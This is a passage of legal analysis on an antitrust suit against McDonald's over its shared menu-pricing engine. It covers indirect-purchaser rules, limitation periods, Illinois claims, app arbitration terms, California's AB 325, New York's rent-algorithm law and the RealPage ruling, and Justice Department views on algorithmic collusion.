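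The indirect-purchaser question depends largely on the same evidence as the conspiracy claim. The difficult case is an owner who never joined the alleged conspiracy but charged about 13 cents more because the neighbour did. Courts disagree about whether a cartel must compensate customers of sellers outside it. Judge Easterbrook wrote in 2003 that such customers suffer the same kind of injury, while other judges have rejected their claims as too speculative.

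*Illinois Brick* limits damages, not court orders, so it wouldn't stop Thomas from asking the judge to end the arrangement.

### Purchases before October 2022

Customers normally have four years to bring a federal antitrust claim for damages, so suits filed in October 2026 would reach back to October 2022. National Law Review's *When Does a Burger Chain's Pricing Tool Become Price Fixing?* (2026) reports that the *Rossi* class starts in January 2019. Nearly half of the class period before filing falls outside the usual limit.

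The four-year limit for suing runs separately from each sale at an inflated price, so a customer could still sue over a burger bought in 2025 even if the conspiracy began in 2019. If a coordinated increase in 2021 still added 20 cents to the price of a burger in 2024, the buyer could claim those 20 cents.

To recover for earlier purchases, the plaintiffs would probably have to show that McDonald's hid the arrangement, or that customers couldn't reasonably have discovered their injury in time. They might cite *Providing meaningful value to our fans, with a side of facts* (Erlinger, 2024), which told customers that franchisees "set menu prices for their restaurants". But the four-year period for suing over a meal bought in January 2019 ended in January 2023, well before Erlinger wrote that.

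McDonald's can answer that its executives discussed its pricing work openly with investors. An ordinary customer would not have learned from those remarks that the engine might use one owner's private sales records to advise another, or that it might follow a 30% rule. The plaintiffs can argue that they learned enough to sue only when Reuters published its investigation in September 2026.

### The two Illinois claims

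Courts generally interpret the Illinois Antitrust Act in line with federal law, so Thomas would need much the same evidence of an agreement. Unlike federal law, the Act lets indirect purchasers claim damages, but it allows only the state's attorney general to bring a class action for them. Federal judges in Illinois have disagreed about whether that restriction applies in their courts. If the judge decided that customers of franchised restaurants were indirect purchasers, Thomas could still claim individual damages under state law but might not be able to claim damages for the Illinois subclass.

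Damages under the state law also depend on the kind of agreement. They triple automatically for price fixing between competitors. For other unreasonable restraints, customers recover their actual loss, and the judge may increase the award if the violation was wilful. On a $50 overcharge, a customer who proved only an unlawful exchange of information might get $50 instead of $150.

The Illinois Consumer Fraud and Deceptive Business Practices Act has a shorter filing deadline of three years. The Illinois Supreme Court held in *Laughlin v. Evanston Hospital* (1990) that the legislature had not intended the Act as an extra way to enforce antitrust law. A high price alone generally isn't an unfair practice under the Act. Thomas would have a stronger claim if he could show that McDonald's misled customers about how restaurants set their prices. The Act also requires the main events of a transaction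 to have happened in Illinois, so a customer who ate in Texas would have difficulty using McDonald's Chicago headquarters to meet that requirement.

### Orders placed in the app

If the terms of the McDonald's app require arbitration and bar class actions, the company could try to remove many customers from the case. The Supreme Court has enforced such terms even when pursuing an antitrust claim individually would cost more than the claim was worth. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), shops that accepted American Express cards could each have recovered at most $38,549 after damages were tripled, while the expert evidence alone would have cost several hundred thousand dollars. The Court still held them to individual arbitration, which would be far less practical for a customer with a $150 claim.

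The judge would have to decide whether each version of the terms covered disputes over menu prices, and whether customers had properly accepted it. If the terms covered every dispute with McDonald's, rather than only orders made in the app, someone who used the app once for a coupon might lose the right to join a class action over meals bought at the counter.

The number of customers affected could be large. In its 2025 annual report, McDonald's set a target of $45 billion in annual worldwide sales to loyalty members by the end of 2027, equal to about a third of its total restaurant sales in 2025. Loyalty members also leave the best records of what they bought, where and at what price. If arbitration removed them from the class, a larger share of those remaining would be people who paid in cash and have no receipts.

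## New laws and enforcement aimed at shared pricing software

A government can sue over prices without accepting an app's terms or asking a judge to certify a class. Antitrust officials are increasingly interested in shared pricing software, and several states have passed laws specifically about it. Thomas doesn't use any of these new laws. He brings his federal claims under the Sherman Act of 1890 and his state claims under general Illinois statutes.

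Most of the new laws cover only rented homes. The one most likely to reach McDonald's is California's.

### California's Assembly Bill 325

Assembly Bill 325 (AB 325) amends the Cartwright Act, California's main antitrust statute. The governor signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 16729* (2025). California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on "competitor data to recommend, align, stabilize, set, or otherwise influence a price". The definition also covers other commercial terms, such as how much a business produces.

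AB 325 probably covers the McDonald's engine, which recommends prices to many separately owned businesses. McDonald's could argue, as Daniel Francis does, that its restaurants don't compete with each other, but the company has confirmed that the engine also uses other chains' prices. Those prices are public, but AB 325 makes no distinction between public and nonpublic competitor data, as Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* points out. Lawmakers first proposed a ban on algorithms that rely on nonpublic competitor data but later dropped it, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025).

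McDonald's might find a better answer in the legislature's floor analysis of the bill, which Paul Weiss quotes. According to the analysis, the bill targets separate firms that share an algorithm, and "Businesses that develop or use their own proprietary pricing tools remain unaffected." That clearly protects McDonald's when it sets prices at its own restaurants, but it's less clear whether it does when thousands of franchisees use the same tool, especially since the company insists that they are independent businesses.

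AB 325 forbids using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy that violates the Cartwright Act, but merely using one isn't illegal. Distribution includes giving others access, so McDonald's couldn't avoid liability by arguing that only the franchisees use the portal. The plaintiffs would still have to prove an unlawful agreement. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* suggests that in practice AB 325 may not forbid anything the Cartwright Act didn't already cover. That seems right about conspiracies, but AB 325 also contains a rule about coercion.

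### Coercing an owner to adopt a price

Under this rule, a person who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm breaks the law if that person "coerces another person to set or adopt a recommended price" for the same or similar products in California. On a plain reading, the rule does not require proof that the restaurants' owners agreed with one another. Franchisees' accounts of pressure from headquarters would be the main evidence for a coercion claim, although they could weaken a conspiracy claim.

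AB 325 doesn't define coercion, but it covers only pressure to adopt a price, not pressure to use the tool. Suppose a California owner charges $4.00 for a burger and the engine recommends $4.50. If McDonald's only requires the owner to discuss the recommendation with an approved consultant, that probably isn't coercion. Threatening to end the franchise unless the owner charges $4.50 almost certainly is.

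A bad mark in a business review falls somewhere between the two, as does much of the public evidence. McDonald's value standard, which coincidentally took effect on the same day as AB 325, covers both owners' use of the tools and their prices. Chris Kempczinski's remark about "pricing non-compliance" is closer to pressure over prices, but it concerned the under-$3 menu, and no public evidence shows that the engine produced that menu's recommended prices.

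McDonald's might also reward owners who follow its advice. Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763 amending the Cartwright Act* says courts may have to decide whether inducements such as discounts for following recommended prices count as coercion. An owner loses little by turning down a small discount, but might feel forced to accept one worth more than the restaurant's yearly profit.

The rule covers pressure to charge less as well as pressure to charge more. If McDonald's forced an owner to sell small fries for $2.00 instead of $2.99, customers would have no overcharge to recover, but the owner might lose money. The Cartwright Act lets anyone whose business suffers from a violation sue for triple damages. Franchisees could therefore have a stronger claim than customers over the company's recent push for lower prices, though they would have to be willing to sue the company that decides whether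 to renew their franchises.

Unlike federal law, California's Cartwright Act allows indirect purchasers to claim damages. This would help customers who paid more because McDonald's had coerced an owner into raising prices, since it would matter less whether the owner had joined a conspiracy. The state's attorney general can also enforce the Act. A companion law, SB 763, increased the Act's criminal and civil penalties, according to Pillsbury.

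### What a California complaint must contain

AB 325 also makes it easier to start a case. A complaint under the Cartwright Act must still contain facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but it doesn't need facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". This applies to every conspiracy claim under the Act, whether or not it involves software. Daily Journal reports that a legislative committee's notes describe the change as a rejection of the stricter standard in *Twombly*, a Supreme Court case about telephone companies.

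A complaint might allege that most of the McDonald's owners in one town accepted the same increase in the price of fries, knowing that the engine had used sales records from all of them. Each owner might have accepted because the increase was profitable whatever the others did. A California judge couldn't dismiss the complaint just because it failed to rule out that explanation. The judge would still have to find an agreement plausible, and the plaintiffs would still have to prove one at trial.

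The difference from federal law may be smaller than it sounds. Under *Twombly*, federal plaintiffs only have to plead facts that suggest an agreement. Morgan Lewis says they generally have to plead facts that exclude independent action, and some courts have come close to requiring this. But plaintiffs normally need evidence that tends to exclude independent action only later, when a defendant asks for judgment without a trial.

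California's pleading rule might not help the McDonald's plaintiffs. Federal judges normally apply federal pleading rules, even to claims under state law. McDonald's could probably move a large class action brought by Californians from state court to federal court because the company is based in another state.

No court appears to have ruled yet on what AB 325's coercion rule means. Rico reports that the law helped make possible the California drivers' suit over Kalibrate's petrol-pricing software, but that suit is only a few months old. It covers purchases back to June 2022, and for the first three and a half years of that period the drivers will probably have to rely on the older parts of the Cartwright Act.

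Timing would be a bigger problem for a coercion claim against McDonald's. New laws don't usually apply to past conduct, so the claim would probably cover only pressure since January 2026, but the large increases the engine reportedly recommended came during and after the pandemic. Thomas has made no California claim, though the lead lawyers could add one if a California customer joined the case.

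### New York's rent law and the ruling against it

New York's law covers only rented homes, but it goes much further than California's. As set out in New York State Senate's *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units* (2025), it applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", which means that the software:

- collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more separately owned landlords
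- processes that information by computer
- recommends rents or other lease terms to a landlord.

The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets a rent based on such a recommendation as having made an unlawful agreement. It also prohibits anyone from helping landlords agree not to compete, including by operating or licensing this kind of software.

A similar law for restaurants would remove the hardest part of the case against McDonald's. The engine performs much the same coordinating function for restaurants, so a franchisee who knew this and charged a recommended price would break the law even without any understanding with another owner.

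RealPage, the rent-software company, sued to block the law on 26 November 2025, less than three weeks before it took effect. According to Foley's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025), the company argued that the law violates the First Amendment by restricting lawful advice and analysis. On 29 September 2026, the day Reuters published its McDonald's investigation, Judge Valerie Caproni in Manhattan temporarily barred New York's attorney general from enforcing the law against landlords who follow recommendations.

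Caproni held that the recommendations are commercial speech even though software generates them, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) explains. A state can restrict such speech, but the restriction must reasonably fit its purpose. Caproni thought New York's rule probably restricted too much because it ignored the difference between public and nonpublic data. On her reading, a landlord would break the law by accepting a rent recommendation from a hired consultant who had collected public rents and analysed them with software. Claims Journal quotes her as ruling that the state can't prohibit "normal commercial conduct just because it is facilitated by software."

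Eslinger's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* (2026) reports that Caproni called the decision a "close call" and found RealPage only "marginally" likely to win. Her order is also narrower than some coverage suggested. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) notes that it leaves the ban on helping landlords to collude in force and doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. The attorney general asked Caproni on 14 October to reconsider. Monterose's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (2026) reports that RealPage had opposed the request by the end of the month. Caproni does not appear to have ruled yet.

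If someone sued McDonald's under AB 325, the company could use RealPage's free speech argument, since California's definition also covers public data. But AB 325 forbids conspiracy and coercion, not following advice, as New York's rule does for landlords. Free speech protections don't cover an agreement to fix prices, and a threat to take away an owner's restaurant is hard to describe as advice. For the same reason, Caproni's ruling doesn't weaken the Section 1 claims in Chicago.

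### Other state laws

At the start of 2026, California, New York and Connecticut had laws specifically about algorithmic pricing, according to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*. Connecticut's law, like New York's, concerns rents. New Jersey followed in July with a rent law that takes effect in July 2027. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler thinks New Jersey's law may be harder to challenge than New York's because it focuses on competitors' nonpublic information and on parallel pricing. Of these four states' laws on shared pricing software, only California's covers restaurant meals.

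Laws on personalised prices don't cover the McDonald's pricing engine, because it recommends prices for a restaurant, while those laws concern sellers who use data about a particular customer to set that customer's price. New York, for example, requires retailers to tell customers when they do this. Judge Jed Rakoff upheld that rule in October 2025, according to Wang's *NY Wins Right to Enforce Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Rules*.

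### The Justice Department's view of recommended prices

Insurers in the MultiPlan case in Chicago argued that they couldn't have conspired because they didn't all use MultiPlan's recommendations in the same way. The US Justice Department responded in March 2025. Its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2025) says that competitors can break Section 1 by agreeing on the starting point for their prices, even if each has some discretion over how often to follow it.

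They relied on *In re High Fructose Corn Syrup* (2002), a Seventh Circuit decision that binds the McDonald's judge. The syrup makers argued that they couldn't have fixed prices because they made many sales below list price. The court answered that an agreement to fix list prices is illegal "even if most or for that matter all transactions occur at lower prices."

This could help the McDonald's plaintiffs with one of their weakest points, the lack of figures on how often US franchisees accept the engine's recommendations. If two owners agreed to start from a recommended price of $4.50, and one later took 20 cents off, the discount wouldn't make their agreement lawful. But the plaintiffs must first show that franchisees agreed to start from the recommended prices.

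The U.S. Department of Justice also argued that competitors can exchange information illegally through an intermediary, which supports Thomas's information claim.

In a footnote, the government's lawyers suggested how plaintiffs might prove an agreement between competitors who had no contact with each other. A software provider could be inviting firms to collude if it tells each one that its competitors have heard the same sales pitch and hints that the software will help them avoid competing. The firms could accept the invitation by using the software. McDonald's has promoted its pricing tools to many owners at once, but it has not publicly suggested that the tools would help them avoid competing with each other, so the plaintiffs have good reason to ask for the presentations that introduced the engine to franchisees.

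The department took no position on whether the insurers had done what the doctors and hospitals alleged. Its legal views don't bind judges, and the guests in the Las Vegas hotel case lost their appeal even though the department supported them. The Federal Trade Commission has taken a similar view of pricing software. In 2024 it joined the department in filings that supported the Atlantic City hotel guests and the Seattle renters who sued Yardi.

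### The threat of criminal charges

According to DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026), Daniel Glad, who leads the department's criminal antitrust enforcement, went further in a speech on 14 May 2026, warning that competitors who fix prices through shared software could face criminal charges. He said cases depend on whether the competitors have agreed with one another. Prosecutors can bring charges if they can prove such an agreement beyond a reasonable doubt. Individuals convicted under Section 1 can go to prison for up to ten years.

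The plaintiffs in Chicago need to show only that an agreement is more likely than not. That will be difficult with the public evidence, and a prosecutor would need much stronger proof.

Glad gave the example of two competitors who adopt the same pricing model, feed it nonpublic data and follow its recommendations. He would ask whether each understood that its data would shape the advice the other received. McDonald's owners may well understand this. But he also said that "intent travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system", and McDonald's owners apparently have a real choice about relying on it but not about contributing to it.

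In the speech, Glad cited both hotel cases as examples of dismissed suits in which the plaintiffs hadn't alleged an agreement among competitors. The Third Circuit has since revived the Atlantic City case.

He also argued that software makes collusion easier to detect because it leaves records of what data went in and who changed the settings, and because engineers, data scientists and account managers may all know how it works. In January 2026 the department paid its first reward to an antitrust whistleblower, $1 million for information about rigged bids in online used-car auctions. Former employees of Tiger Analytics have talked to Reuters about the engine, but nothing they reportedly said shows that franchisees agreed with each other.

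The department can also bring a civil case and ask for changes to the software. Its settlement with RealPage requires the company to use rental data that is at least a year old and bars it from reporting rents for areas smaller than a state. Under similar terms, the McDonald's engine could use data on how customers across Illinois responded to last year's prices, but it couldn't use last month's sales at one restaurant to recommend prices for another owner's restaurant across town.

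### Whether any agency is examining McDonald's

No federal or state agency appears to have said publicly that it is examining McDonald's pricing engine. In late October, Kelley Drye described the Justice Department's position alongside the allegations against McDonald's and mentioned no inquiry. The Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times and the Reuters analysis in Claims Journal didn't mention one either. Agencies often investigate for months before announcing anything, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that there is no investigation.

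The Justice Department could also take part without opening its own investigation. It filed its statement in the MultiPlan case in response to the insurers' motions to dismiss, and it could do the same if McDonald's moves to dismiss.
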